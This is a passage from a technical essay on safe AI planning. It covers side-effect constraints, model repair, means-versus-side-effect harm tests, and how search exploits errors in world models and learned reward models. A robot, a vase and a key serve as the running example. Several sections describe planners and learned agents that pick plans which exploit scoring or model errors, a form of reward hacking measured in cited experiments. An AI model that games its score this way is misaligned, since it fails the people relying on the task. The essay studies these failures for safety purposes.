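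One approach is to put the constraint into the model before the search starts. In *Shielded FOND*, Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues compare three ways of doing this for problems where actions can have several outcomes. The first adds the constraint as a goal that the whole course of the plan must satisfy. The second blocks all further actions after a violation. The third uses regression to give each action a precondition that prevents the violation. In their experiments, the second and third methods were much more effective than the first, which lets the planner explore many states that can no longer lead to a solution.

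With the third method, take-key would gain the precondition note-on-desk, and a heuristic could then detect that the note is necessary. Cross-gallery would gain a precondition that is never true when the vase is intact. Any planner that respects the model's preconditions, including MCTS, would obey both rules. This is safer than having MCTS check only the outcomes it samples, which might not include a rare accident. Bonassi and colleagues can also express rules about the past, such as forbidding a cleaning robot to leave a room before cleaning all of it.

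Standard planning languages adopted weaker versions of these constraints. *PDDL*, the manual for an early version of the most widely used planning language, reuses the example of files and tapes. But its "safety constraints" have to hold only at the end of the plan, so a constraint on key-on-desk would permit plan C. According to planning.wiki, a reference site for these languages, planners offer little or no support for this feature and people rarely use it. *Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) later added constraints on the states a plan passes through. Some are strict, while others are preferences that a plan may violate for a penalty.

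### What Weld and Etzioni left open

Weld and Etzioni describe their paper as a call to arms, and they don't claim that these constraints are the right way to define harm. Their method relies on the classical assumptions, which may not hold in a real storeroom, where someone might move the vase into the corridor while the robot is on its way.

The constraints also can't express degrees of harm. An agent has to break some eggs to make an omelette, but it shouldn't break more than it needs. Weld and Etzioni suggest a further constraint to minimise the use of valuable resources. However, the planner might then have to compare every possible plan, and they had rejected utility functions to avoid that difficulty.

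These constraints also don't cover the second half of Asimov's rule, which forbids harm through inaction. One could extend the constraints so that the agent prevents other people's violations and cleans up after them. But the agent doesn't know what those people are trying to do, so it might tidy away something they are still using. It might also spend all its time looking for dangers and neglect useful work. Weld and Etzioni expect people would find such an agent extremely annoying.

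### Prohibition by omission

HTN planning prohibits plans by omission. If no method mentions the gallery, the planner can't use it. The planner can follow only the procedures its methods describe, whereas a dont-disturb constraint forbids one kind of change and allows everything else.

Leaving a route out of a method is a weak safeguard because nothing in the method explains the omission. Suppose someone later writes a method for watering a plant in the lab and sends the robot through the gallery. The delivery methods still avoid the vase, but nothing in them shows that the gallery was left out on purpose. The planner accepts the new method, and the robot breaks the vase on its way to the plant. A dont-disturb constraint on the vase would also apply to the new task, and a planner such as SHOP2 could check it at every step.

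A constraint can reject a bad method but can't always repair it. If the method for deliver-parcel left out go-back and return-key, the planner would return plan B. Adding restore(key-on-desk) as a strict check would rule out plan B, but the planner would then find no plan, because no method includes the two missing steps.

Some hierarchical planners can take actions that their methods don't call for. *Probabilistic Hierarchical Goal Network Planning with UCT* (Chan, Roberts and Nau, 2026) studies a variant of HTN planning in which methods break goals into subgoals, but the planner may take any applicable action at any point. This helps the planner recover from unexpected outcomes and fill gaps in the methods.

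The same freedom means that leaving a behaviour out of the methods no longer prevents it. Suppose the only method for reaching the lab has at-corridor as its first subgoal. The planner can ignore the method and cross the gallery, which takes one action instead of two. The methods can guide the search at first, but one of the two algorithms that Chan and colleagues test converges on the best policy as the number of simulations grows. If fewer actions are better and nothing penalises breaking the vase, that policy goes through the gallery.

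Whether this matters depends on why the author left something out. If the author didn't think of the gallery, letting the planner use it when the corridor is blocked is an improvement, but if the author left it out to protect the vase, letting the planner use it defeats that purpose. The planner can't tell these cases apart unless someone states the prohibition. *PDDL* lets people mark an action as usable only inside written decompositions. According to the manual, this option is meant for actions whose preconditions aren't fully known, but it would also stop a planner from inserting cross-gallery on its own.

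### Repairing the model

Another approach is to change the actions until no plan can lead to the unwanted outcome. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) starts by giving a planner the unwanted outcome as its goal. Any plan the planner finds shows how things can go wrong. The method then looks for the smallest set of changes that makes this goal unreachable. Three kinds of change are useful: adding a precondition to an action, removing a fact from those the action adds, and adding a fact to those it deletes. None of these can create a new way to reach the outcome.

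Their example is an approval process in which no application should be both escalated over concerns about the client and approved. A planner finds that this can happen if the application is submitted, escalated and then approved directly. One possible fix is to require confirmation that the client is safe before direct approval.

Pozanco and colleagues tested several methods on 90 problems, 40 of them synthetic and 50 from standard planning domains, with a limit of 30 minutes each:

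| Method | Problems repaired |
|---|---|
| Pick one fact in the unwanted outcome and stop every action from adding it | 90 |
| List up to 100 plans, then find the fewest changes that block them all | 49 |
| Depth-first search through possible changes, up to 15 deep | 43 |
| Breadth-first search through possible changes | 42 |
| List up to 10,000 plans, then find the fewest changes that block them all | 40 |
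| MCTS through possible changes | 33 |

The method that repaired every problem was also the fastest, but it often made more changes than necessary. In the largest synthetic problems it made 64 changes when 40 were enough. Breadth-first search always finds the smallest repair if it finishes, but it often ran out of time. MCTS treated longer plans and longer solving times as signs that it was close to a repair, but these signs were unreliable.

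A small repair can still be a bad one. Some of the repairs added preconditions that could never be true, such as a block standing on top of itself. Others required an instrument to be calibrated before the robot could calibrate it. Pozanco and colleagues suggest preventing such repairs by restricting which changes the program may make.

Applying the method to the storeroom reveals a more serious problem. Suppose the model has a fluent vase-broken, which cross-gallery adds, and the unwanted outcome is {vase-broken}. Each of these repairs takes one change:

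| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Cross-gallery gains a precondition that is never true | The robot uses the corridor |
| Take-key no longer adds have-key | The vase is safe, but the planner finds no way to deliver the parcel |
| Cross-gallery no longer adds vase-broken | The model predicts that the vase survives, and the robot breaks it |

All three count as optimal because the formal problem requires only that the unwanted outcome become unreachable in the model, not that ordinary goals stay achievable. The third repair is the most dangerous, and the fastest method makes only that kind. In an approval process, the model can serve as the rulebook, so changing an effect changes what the software does. But a robot's model describes physical events, and editing it doesn't make the vase less fragile. For a robot, the safe choice is to allow only new preconditions, because the robot can obey those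 by not taking the action when they aren't met.

A sound repair restricts every planner that uses the repaired model, whatever its architecture. But it can only make an outcome unreachable at every moment, so it can't replace restore. Making {delivered, have-key} unreachable would rule out plan C along with plan B, because in plan C the robot is still holding the key when it hands over the parcel.

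### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

Dont-disturb treats all violations alike, but many people judge harm differently if an agent uses it to achieve its goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) turns this distinction into a test for finished plans. People first assign values to facts, with negative values for harmful ones. A harmful fact in the final state is a means to the goal if removing it from the effects of some of the plan's actions would stop the plan from achieving part of the goal. If an action's preconditions fail in the altered plan, the test skips that action and continues with the next.

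They apply the test to two well-known thought experiments. In the first, a bystander diverts a runaway trolley from five people onto a track where it kills one. If the diverted trolley didn't kill that person, the five would still survive, so the death is a side effect. In the second, the bystander pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. If he didn't end up dead on the track, the trolley would kill the five, so his death is a means. A rule against using harm as a means permits the first plan and forbids the second.

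The broken vase in plan A is a side effect, so it doesn't violate the rule against harmful means. A stricter rule in the same paper forbids any harm that the agent could have avoided by leaving out some of the plan's actions. It rejects plan A because the vase survives if the robot doesn't cross the gallery. If the missing key also counts as harm, the stricter rule rejects plan B too and permits plan C.

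Whether a harm counts as a means or a side effect can depend on how people write the model, even when the robot's behaviour is identical. In the parcel problem, take-key has two separate effects, adding have-key and deleting key-on-desk. If the harm is that the key is no longer on the desk, the test removes only the second effect. The robot still has the key and delivers the parcel, so the harm counts as a side effect. But a modeller could instead use a single variable for the key's location, with the values "desk" and "robot", and treat "robot" as harmful. Removing this effect leaves the key on the desk and the robot outside the lab, so the same harm counts as a means.

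The test's inputs are the model, the values and the finished plan, so its result for plan A is the same whether regression, A* or MCTS produced the plan. The causal links of a partial-order plan offer a quick clue because they show which effects later actions rely on, but they aren't always enough. Lindner and colleagues describe a plan that lights a room with both an electric lamp and a candle to make an object visible. The object stays visible if either light is removed, so the test must also consider removing both.

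Checking such combinations makes it hard in general to decide whether a plan avoids harmful means. The problem is co-NP-complete, and no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. An "Asimovian" rule, which forbids any harm that a different plan could have prevented, is even harder to check because it requires searching for other plans. This is PSPACE-complete, like planning itself. Checking a rule that only forbids certain actions takes one pass through the plan.

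All these tests apply to a finished plan. In *Moral Planning*, Benninger (2018) explores ways to generate plans that satisfy a do-no-harm rule from the start. When harm is a means to the goal, regression can reveal it before the plan is complete. Suppose the key were sealed inside the vase, so that take-key required vase-broken. A regression planner would then list vase-broken among its subgoals, where a person or program could notice it.

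## How search exploits errors in its model or its scoring

A constraint such as dont-disturb(vase-intact) can't protect the vase if the model leaves out that crossing the gallery breaks it. Such errors do more damage in planning than in ordinary prediction because a planner compares many plans and returns the one that looks best, so it tends to choose plans that the errors make look better than they are. "Exploiting" an error means only this and requires no intention to deceive.

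### Wrong models, wrong scores and missed outcomes

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, and J_T(π) is its expected total reward if the world follows the transition model T. Two transition models T and T′ are exploitable if some pair of policies satisfies

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

A planner that uses a model T′ of the real world T can prefer plan π′ even though plan π is better in T. Reward hacking has the same form, but with one world and two reward functions, the intended one and the one the planner uses.

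In the parcel problem, suppose people want the parcel delivered and the vase intact. The planner can go wrong in three ways:

- Wrong model: the description of cross-gallery leaves out the broken vase, so plan A looks like a three-step success and beats plan B.
- Wrong score: the model is right, but a program learned the score from examples of fast deliveries in rooms without vases, so it rates plan A above plan B.
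- Missed outcome: the model and the score are both right, but the planner samples too few futures. If the robot breaks the vase on one crossing in a hundred, 100 simulated crossings have a 37% chance of including no breakage.

You can tell these failures apart by correcting one part at a time. More sampling usually fixes the third failure, but it doesn't fix the other two and can make them worse.

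The same paper proves that model exploitation is essentially unavoidable when the planner can choose from a large enough set of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies in their exact real-world order and models that rate them all the same. The proof shows that a wrongly ranked pair of policies exists, but not that a given search will find one. The paper also defines a looser standard that ignores small ranking errors, and derives a planning horizon within which a planner can meet it.

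### The optimizer's curse

Even if each plan's score is right on average, a planner that picks the highest score can overestimate the plan it chooses. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis. For example, suppose several plans are each worth exactly 10 points, and the planner's estimate of each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will, on average, be above 10.

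| Plans compared | Average estimate for the top-rated plan | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 10 |
| 3 | 10.85 | 10 |
| 10 | 11.54 | 10 |
| 100 | 12.51 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 13.24 | 10 |

Choosing the plan with the highest estimated value tends to produce an overestimate, even when each individual estimate is unbiased. The overestimate grows with the number of plans. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) links it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an item tends to win it. When students bid for a jar worth $8.00, the average winning bid was $10.01.

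When all the plans are equally good, the planner overestimates the plan it picks but loses nothing by picking it. Its choices get worse when some estimates are less reliable than others. Suppose the planner knows that plan B is worth exactly 10, while every rival is worth 9 but is estimated with the same random error as before. The planner then picks a worse plan 16% of the time with one rival, 82% of the time with ten, and almost always with a hundred.

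The problem is smaller when the options' true values differ more, because errors then change the ranking less often. Smith and Winkler's correction to their paper (2007) changed the size of the disappointment in their simulations but confirmed that it shrinks as those differences grow.

One response is to compare fewer plans. A commenter on the AI alignment post *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs* argued that an agent that understood the curse would refuse to generate all possible plans and pick the top-rated one, because it would foresee that this plan would probably exploit an error in the scoring. But considering only two or three plans helps little if the process that proposes them has already selected them for a high score.

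### A longer search against a wrong model

*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured what happens when a planner searches for longer in a learned world model. The models are neural networks that predict how the features of a camera image will change. One of the planners, the cross-entropy method, samples 300 action sequences and keeps the 30 with the best predicted scores. It then samples new sequences around those 30 and repeats.

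In one task, where an agent has to go through a door between two rooms, Tian and colleagues ran the current plan in a simulator after every iteration. The success rate peaked at 56% after 11 iterations, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling throughout, so the planner continued to score its plans as improving after their success rate had begun to drop.

Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, the figure was at most 8%, and in two of those six it was zero.

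The predicted cost barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones. Restricting the planner to actions within the range of the training data helped in the two-room task, but did not change the failure rate in a task where a robot arm moves a cube. There, the planner combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

A consistency check did help. A small network infers which actions would connect the predicted states, and the planner penalizes plans whose actions don't match. This raised success in the two-room task from 39% to 76% without retraining the world model.

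### Search against learned human preferences

In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), the planner used the same simulator that the robot acted in, so its model was correct and only its score could be wrong. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people optimize it.

Bakshi and Bose learned the score from pairs of clips, where a person or a program had chosen the better clip. Their tasks included two simulated walking robots, called HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that opens a drawer or slides a plate. For each task they first trained a policy to imitate recorded behaviour. The planner then sampled 256 variations on that policy's next 20 actions, scored them and averaged them. Each variation's weight was proportional to

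exp(score / λ)

The temperature λ sets how hard the planner searches. At λ = 3 the planner mixes many plans, which Bakshi and Bose call gentle search. At λ = 0.01 it puts nearly all the weight on the top-scoring plan, which they call hard search. The table gives the average true return, so higher is better.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
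|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no search | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Perfect score, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |
| Learned score, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned score, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |

With the learned score, hard search did worse than no search in every column. With human labels, the arm never opened the drawer in 20 runs, although the imitation policy opened it every time. The results with the perfect score show that hard search itself wasn't the problem, except on Hopper. There the planner looked only 20 steps ahead and the robot often fell over later than that, so even a perfect score led to bad choices.

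The score learned from human labels had agreed with 97% of the human choices that Bakshi and Bose held back for testing. They could not foresee the problem from this figure because the test clips came from the same recordings as the training clips, while the planner had to rank its own proposals. One drawer score had 88% accuracy on held-out pairs, but its correlation with the true return was only 0.07 across the planner's proposals. The Hopper score, by contrast, had a correlation of 0.08 on the recorded data and 0.66 on the proposals.

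The other reason is that the accuracy figure left out the hardest comparisons. The person answered "can't tell" for 55 of the 300 drawer pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose replaced all 300 answers with the true ranking, but never when they used the true ranking without those 55 pairs. A planner that refines a nearly finished plan has to choose between very similar options, and those were the pairs missing from the data.

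They also proved a limit on how much a planner can lose. Let σ be the standard deviation of the score's errors across the proposals. The true gain from searching can differ from the predicted gain by at most

σ × s

where s measures how far the planner concentrates its weight. If it spreads the weight evenly over the best k of N plans, s = √(N/k − 1). Averaging all 256 plans gives s = 0. Picking the single best gives s ≈ 16, so in the worst case the planner loses sixteen times the typical error compared with what it expected.

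Search against a learned score sometimes succeeds. In a window-opening task, it raised the return from 295 to between 375 and 392. With 2,000 synthetic labels, hard search also became safe for the drawer task, but not for the plate task.

The safest remedy was to check the score on 100 pairs of the planner's own proposals and search less when it ranked them badly. This kept 86% to 94% of the imitation policy's return on the drawer and plate tasks, though with human labels it did so by not searching at all. Another remedy was to use half of the 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour, which raised the drawer result under hard search from 504 to 834.

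All the experiments ran in simulation with small networks, and the two researchers provided the human drawer and plate labels themselves. Most of the 100-pair checks also ranked the pairs by true return, which nobody would have for a real robot.

### A game where search was not fooled

*Searching Beyond the Data* (Segan, Pysher and colleagues, 2026) found much less exploitation in the video game *Heroes of the Storm*. In a draft before each match, two teams of five take turns banning and picking characters from a pool of 90. The researchers trained a network on 1.94 million logged drafts to predict the winner, then used MCTS to pick characters with the highest predicted chance of winning.

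The search moved away from the training data. In 63% of its teams, at least one trio of characters had appeared together fewer than 25 times in training, compared with 5% of human teams. But when the researchers checked the network against 260,539 later games between people, its predictions were no less accurate for rare teams than for common ones. They did find the optimizer's curse. The 10% of human teams whose combinations the network rated highest won about 1.4 percentage points less often than predicted, whether the teams were rare or common.

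To measure the effect on search, they built simulated worlds in which every team had a known strength. Replacing the learned values with the true ones raised the search's chance of winning by 1.6 points. Yet the search didn't systematically overestimate its own teams. Its estimates averaged 0.6 points below the true values, and the uncertainty range included zero. Both results can hold because underrating a good team also makes the search miss good moves, but doesn't inflate its estimate of the team it picks.

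The amount and quality of the data probably explain much of the difference from the robot experiments. Segan and colleagues had nearly two million games, and only one of the search's 17,200 teams contained a trio that had never appeared in training. Their value function also became exploitable when they computed its input statistics in a way that leaked the results of the training games. Search then found teams that the value function scored higher but independent models rated lower.

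The evidence is weaker for the teams that search selects, because people chose all the teams in the real games and the statistical model behind the simulated worlds understated the uncertainty about teams that search selected.

Keeping the search close to familiar teams by forbidding rare trios reduced performance by 2.2 to 2.7 points in most settings, more than the value errors had. Training the search under the same restriction cut the loss from 2.6 points to 1.1. *SAFER* (2026), a study of planning for self-driving cars, describes the same trade-off. A planner that stays where its model is reliable gives up any improvement that lies beyond the training data.

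### Search that distorts its own value estimates

Search can also create errors in a value function that was accurate without it. In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) took MR.Q, a learning program that chooses actions with a policy network, and had a three-step search choose the actions during training instead. Performance fell on 16 of 17 simulated control tasks, while the value estimates rose well above the returns the program achieved.

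The cause was a mismatch in the training data. The value function was still used to estimate how well the policy network's actions would do, but the data now contained the search's actions. The policy network's actions were therefore rare in the data, and the value function tended to overestimate them. A poor world model doesn't explain the result, because the same search helped another program, TD-MPC2, on most of the same tasks, and its model was about as accurate.

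Chang and colleagues reduced the overestimates by training ten value functions and using the lowest estimate. On one group of tasks, adding search had lowered the normalized score from 1.46 to 0.67. The ten value functions and a few smaller changes raised the score with search to 1.54.

This kind of caution works only if the value functions make different mistakes. Bakshi and Bose tried a similar method with five learned scores. It raised the drawer result from 504 to 801 with synthetic labels but had little effect with human labels. Scores trained on the same labels often share their errors, so their disagreement can greatly understate how wrong they are. In the drafting game, penalizing disagreement among 20 models barely changed which teams the search picked.

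### Traps that averaging hides

Sampling can fail even with a perfect model and a perfect score. Chang and colleagues describe a chain in which, at each step, one of ten actions leads forward and the other nine make the reward unreachable. A random search that samples 1,000 sequences has a 63% chance of finding the right one if the chain has three steps, but only a one in ten million chance if it has ten.

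In games, a search can also overlook a short route to defeat. Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied "shallow traps", positions where one wrong move lets the opponent force a win within a few moves. These traps are unlikely in Go but common in chess, even in grandmaster games. UCT, the usual form of MCTS, failed to identify them. Minimax search, which examines every reply to a fixed depth and assumes that the opponent picks the best one, found them.

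Suppose a move allows 20 replies. One wins immediately for the opponent, and the other 19 leave the player winning. Random replies give the move an average value of 0.95, while minimax gives it 0. UCT gradually shifts its samples towards the winning reply, but the earlier samples stay in the average. If the first 1,000 simulations average 0.9 and every later one is a loss, the average takes another 500 simulations to fall to 0.6. If the alternative move is worth 0.6 and time runs out before then, the program plays the losing move.

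Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, found that averaging can still be useful. When neither program had any knowledge of chess strategy, UCT did much better than minimax with a similar amount of computation. With a good formula for evaluating positions, however, UCT with 50,000 simulations played only about as well as a minimax search that looked two moves ahead, one by each player.

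The parcel robot has no opponent, which makes the search easier. Ramanujan and colleagues point out that a single agent can settle on one good sequence of actions, while an opponent keeps switching to replies that the search hasn't yet examined. A robot in a public building may face something closer to an opponent if somebody wants to make it fail. Without an opponent, the comparable danger is a rare accident that the samples miss.

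### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Lookahead pathology occurs when more search leads to worse decisions. Beal, Nau and Pearl found it in minimax search in the early 1980s, using artificial games. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can also occur in UCT.

In their games, every position is a win for one player or the other. A parameter called the critical rate sets how often a wrong move is available. At a critical rate of 1, each position that a player can win has exactly one winning move. With two moves per position, one can compute how many of the positions below each of the first player's opening moves are still wins for that player:

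| Levels below the opening move | Wins below the right move | Wins below the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 5 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

If the search spreads its samples evenly over the tree and averages the results, the gap between the scores of right and wrong moves halves with each level. In a deep tree, the scores are almost the same even when the program evaluates every position perfectly, because the averages include many moves that a sensible player would never make.

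Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that UCT behaves this way at a critical rate of 1 if its exploration constant is large enough. The constant would have to be about 330 for a search of only 100 positions, while values around 1 are typical, so their experiments are more informative. They generated 500 games for each setting and gave UCT between 10 and 100,000 simulations. At a critical rate of 1, decisions got worse with more search at every exploration constant they tried. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many possible moves and the constant was high, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

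Minimax showed the same problem at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging isn't the only cause. Nguyen and Ramanujan also estimated that 40% to 50% of the chess positions they sampled had a critical rate above 0.9. But they did not establish whether the pathology affects UCT in real applications, and they recommend plotting decision quality against the amount of search before relying on it.

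### Which failures belong to which planner

A false model can mislead all four kinds of planner. Suppose the goal is {delivered, vase-intact} but cross-gallery no longer deletes vase-intact. Regression can now carry vase-intact back through the gallery:

| Subgoals | Action | New subgoals |
|---|---|---|
| delivered, vase-intact | hand-over | at-lab, vase-intact |
| at-lab, vase-intact | cross-gallery | at-store, have-key, vase-intact |
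| at-store, have-key, vase-intact | take-key | at-store, key-on-desk, vase-intact |

All the facts in the last set are true at the start, so the planner returns plan A as a valid solution. A* also returns it, as does MCTS with enough samples. An optimal planner takes a false shortcut whenever it looks shorter than every real route. A satisficing planner may happen to return a real route first. If a model of a large building wrongly showed 1% of the locked doors as open, optimal plans would go through those doors more often than chance.

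A wrong learned score affects fewer planners. When the goal is exact, regression and forward search check whether each of its conditions holds, so they have no learned judgement of success to exploit. Errors in a learned heuristic can make a forward planner waste time or find a longer plan, but the plan still has to reach the goal in the model. The planner loses this protection if it stops at a fixed depth and picks the state with the best estimate.

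MCTS can exploit scoring errors when a learned value function or reward model scores the outcomes. If it plays games to the end and uses the exact result, it has no learned score to exploit. The problem also affects planners that don't use tree search. Of the 2026 experiments described here, only the drafting study used MCTS, while the robot studies used other methods that sample whole sequences of actions.

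Learned scores now also guide searches outside robotics. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys systems that use MCTS to explore different lines of reasoning in a language model, often with a learned reward model to rate the steps or the final answer.

MCTS and similar methods are the main ones that can miss an outcome because they sample too little. Regression and A* apply the listed effects of each action exactly. Under the classical assumptions there are no rare outcomes to miss, though the model may simply have left out those that can happen in a real storeroom.

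HTN planning limits these failures by limiting which plans the planner compares. With the corridor method alone, the false description of cross-gallery does no harm, because no allowed plan uses it. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018), in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a general bound that explains the trade-off. They use "planner overfitting" for behaviour that a planner has fitted to the errors in its model. If the planner may choose only from a restricted set of policies, its loss compared with the best policy in the real world is at most

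(loss from the restriction) + 2 × (largest error in the model's value for any allowed policy)

Removing options can increase the first term but not the second. In experiments on small random problems, Arumugam and colleagues restricted planners by shortening the planning horizon or adding random actions. Moderate restrictions worked best when the model was learned from little data, and weaker ones worked best as the model improved. They didn't test hierarchical task networks (HTNs), but the methods people write for HTNs restrict a planner in the same sense.

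A short list of options doesn't protect a planner from errors in its model. If the only method uses the corridor and the model wrongly predicts that the key still fits the lab door, the HTN planner sends the robot to a door it can't open. With more than one method, the planner can also rank the remaining plans wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that wrong rankings are harder to rule out when simplifying a model than when simplifying a reward. For almost any finite set of policies, there is a simplified reward function that never reverses the true ranking of any two of them, but the same conditions don't guarantee that a transition model can be simplified this safely.

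## What a person can read from a plan and from the search behind it

People can stop a bad plan before a robot carries it out, but only if they notice the problem. "Interpretable" can mean at least four things here. In the parcel problem, a colleague might want to know:

- what the robot will do
- why each step is in the plan, for example why the robot takes the key
- why the planner chose this plan over another, for example the gallery over the corridor
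- what the planner will do on a different problem, such as next week's delivery

The planners differ on these questions:

| Planner | What the robot will do | Why each step is there | Why this plan over another | What it will do next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and partial-order planning | The full plan | The search records it | Conflicts with subgoals, or costs if the planner is optimal | Clear if the planner is optimal, otherwise it depends on the search order |
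| Forward search | The full plan | A program can work it out from the finished plan | A proof about costs from A*, but only an estimate from greedy search | Same as for regression |
| HTN planning | The full plan, grouped into tasks | The methods show which task each step belongs to | Often only that no method allows the alternative | Often easy to tell from the methods |
| MCTS | Usually just the next action | A program can work it out only if the model has named facts | Average rewards and visit counts | Hard to tell, because of sampling and learned values |

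### Reading the steps

Plan A is the same three steps whether regression or A* found it. MCTS usually commits to one action and then searches again. The most visited path through its tree looks like a plan, but the next search may produce a different one, so a person has less to approve in advance.

Most planners print a list of action names, which can be hard for non-experts to follow. *PlanVerb* (Canal, Krivić and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that turns such lists into English sentences, once someone has labelled each action with a verb and its grammatical parts. In a survey of 42 people, the explanations in these descriptions helped users answer questions about the plan.

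PlanVerb can also shorten a plan by merging repeated actions. If a robot goes from X to Y and then from Y to Z, the summary describes one trip from X to Z, and the most abstract setting leaves out Y. Suppose the storeroom model had a single "go" action, with the gallery and the corridor as intermediate stops. The shortest summaries of plans A and B would then be identical: the robot takes the key, goes to the lab and hands over the parcel. The summary would leave out the gallery, the one detail that might have worried the colleague.

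### The purpose of each step

Seegebarth, Müller and colleagues (2012), in *Making Hybrid Plans More Clear to Human Users*, explain plan steps with formal proofs. They write CR(s, p, s′) when step s supplies fact p to step s′, which is what a causal link records, and Nec(s) when the plan needs step s. Two of their rules use causal links:

CR(s, g, goal) ⇒ Nec(s)

CR(s, p, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

A plan needs a step if the step achieves part of the goal or supplies something to another needed step. In plan A, hand-over achieves delivered, so the plan needs it. Cross-gallery supplies at-lab to hand-over, and take-key supplies have-key to cross-gallery. The robot therefore takes the key so that it can get into the lab, where it has to hand over the parcel.

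A step is needed only relative to a particular plan. The same rules prove that plan A needs cross-gallery, although the robot could have used the corridor, so a proof that a step has a purpose doesn't show that there was no better option.

A third rule covers HTN planning. DR(s, m, s′) means that method m introduced step s when it replaced task s′:

DR(s, m, s′) ∧ Nec(s′) ⇒ Nec(s)

The tasks that people give the planner count as necessary from the start. Seegebarth and colleagues also let a task inherit causal links from the steps inside it. Enter-lab needs the key and belongs to go-to-lab, so go-to-lab needs the key too. For plan C, a program can therefore answer the question about the key at several levels:

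- The robot takes the key to unlock the lab door (enter-lab).
- It takes the key to get to the lab (go-to-lab).
- Taking the key is part of delivering a parcel (deliver-parcel).

The third rule is needed to explain return-key. If the goal is {delivered}, no later step uses key-on-desk, so causal links don't explain why the plan puts the key back. The decomposition explains this step as part of delivering a parcel, but it doesn't include the colleague who needs the key, because the person who wrote the method left that out.

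### Recovering causal links from a finished plan

Partial-order planners record causal links as they search, but a program can also reconstruct them from any valid STRIPS plan. For each precondition, it looks back through the plan for the most recent action that added the fact. If no action added it, the initial state supplies it. Plan A has six links:

| Supplier | Fact | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
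| initial state | at-store | take-key |
| initial state | key-on-desk | take-key |
| initial state | at-store | cross-gallery |
| take-key | have-key | cross-gallery |
| cross-gallery | at-lab | hand-over |
| hand-over | delivered | the goal |

The result is the same if A* found the plan, so part of the advantage of causal links comes from the plan format rather than from backward search. PlanVerb computes its explanations from finished plans in a similar way. *A Comparative Analysis of Plan Repair in HTN Planning* (Goldman, Zaidins and colleagues) describes a system that stores causal links for plans from SHOP3, an HTN planner that searches forward. The system uses these links to find which part of a plan an unexpected event has broken.

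Decompositions are harder to recover, because different methods can produce the same sequence of actions. Seegebarth and colleagues therefore take the decomposition from a record of the planning process. Reconstructing causal links also requires a model with named preconditions and effects, which MCTS may not have if it plans with a simulator.

The table of links is a correct and complete causal explanation of plan A, but it omits the broken vase because causal links include only effects that a later step or the goal uses. A colleague could check every link, find no mistake and approve the plan. To reveal the damage, a program would have to list the facts that differ between the initial and final states, as in the definition of fluent side effects.

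Explanations of this kind may not help people judge whether their work is correct, either. In *Plan, Repair, Execute, Explain* (2014), Bercher, Biundo and colleagues asked 59 people to connect the parts of a home theatre by following an electronic assistant's instructions. Thirty also saw two explanations of why a step was necessary. They were slightly less confident than the others that they had connected everything correctly (4.50 compared with 4.66 on a five-point scale), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

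Some participants said they were certain although they had forgotten to connect some of the cables, so lower confidence isn't necessarily a bad result. For safety, it would have been more useful to measure whether the explanations helped people notice missing cables. Some participants also disliked that the explanations appeared without anyone asking for them.

### Why the planner chose this plan

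As shown earlier, when A* stops with plan A, at a cost of 3, it has proved that every remaining route costs at least 4, so plan A is the cheapest. Greedy search chooses the state after the gallery because the estimated remaining cost there is 1, compared with 2 in the corridor, but these estimates don't prove that the gallery plan is cheaper overall.

Even if a forward planner never generated the plan a person has in mind, it can simulate that plan and report the first step that fails. For example, if the colleague suggests leaving the key on the desk and using the corridor, the simulation stops at enter-lab, which requires have-key.

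If the suggested plan works, the person may want to compare it with the planner's choice. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) studied questions of the form "why A rather than B?" They showed 15 people plans from three domains and collected 168 questions. About 90% were contrastive questions of this kind, and the most common type, with 75 questions, was about why an action was in the plan.

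Their program turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the model, plans again and shows the two plans side by side. If the colleague asks why the robot crosses the gallery, the program forbids the action cross-gallery and finds plan B. The colleague can then see that avoiding the gallery takes one more step. But the program compares only actions and costs, so the colleague wouldn't learn about the vase unless the display also compared the final states.

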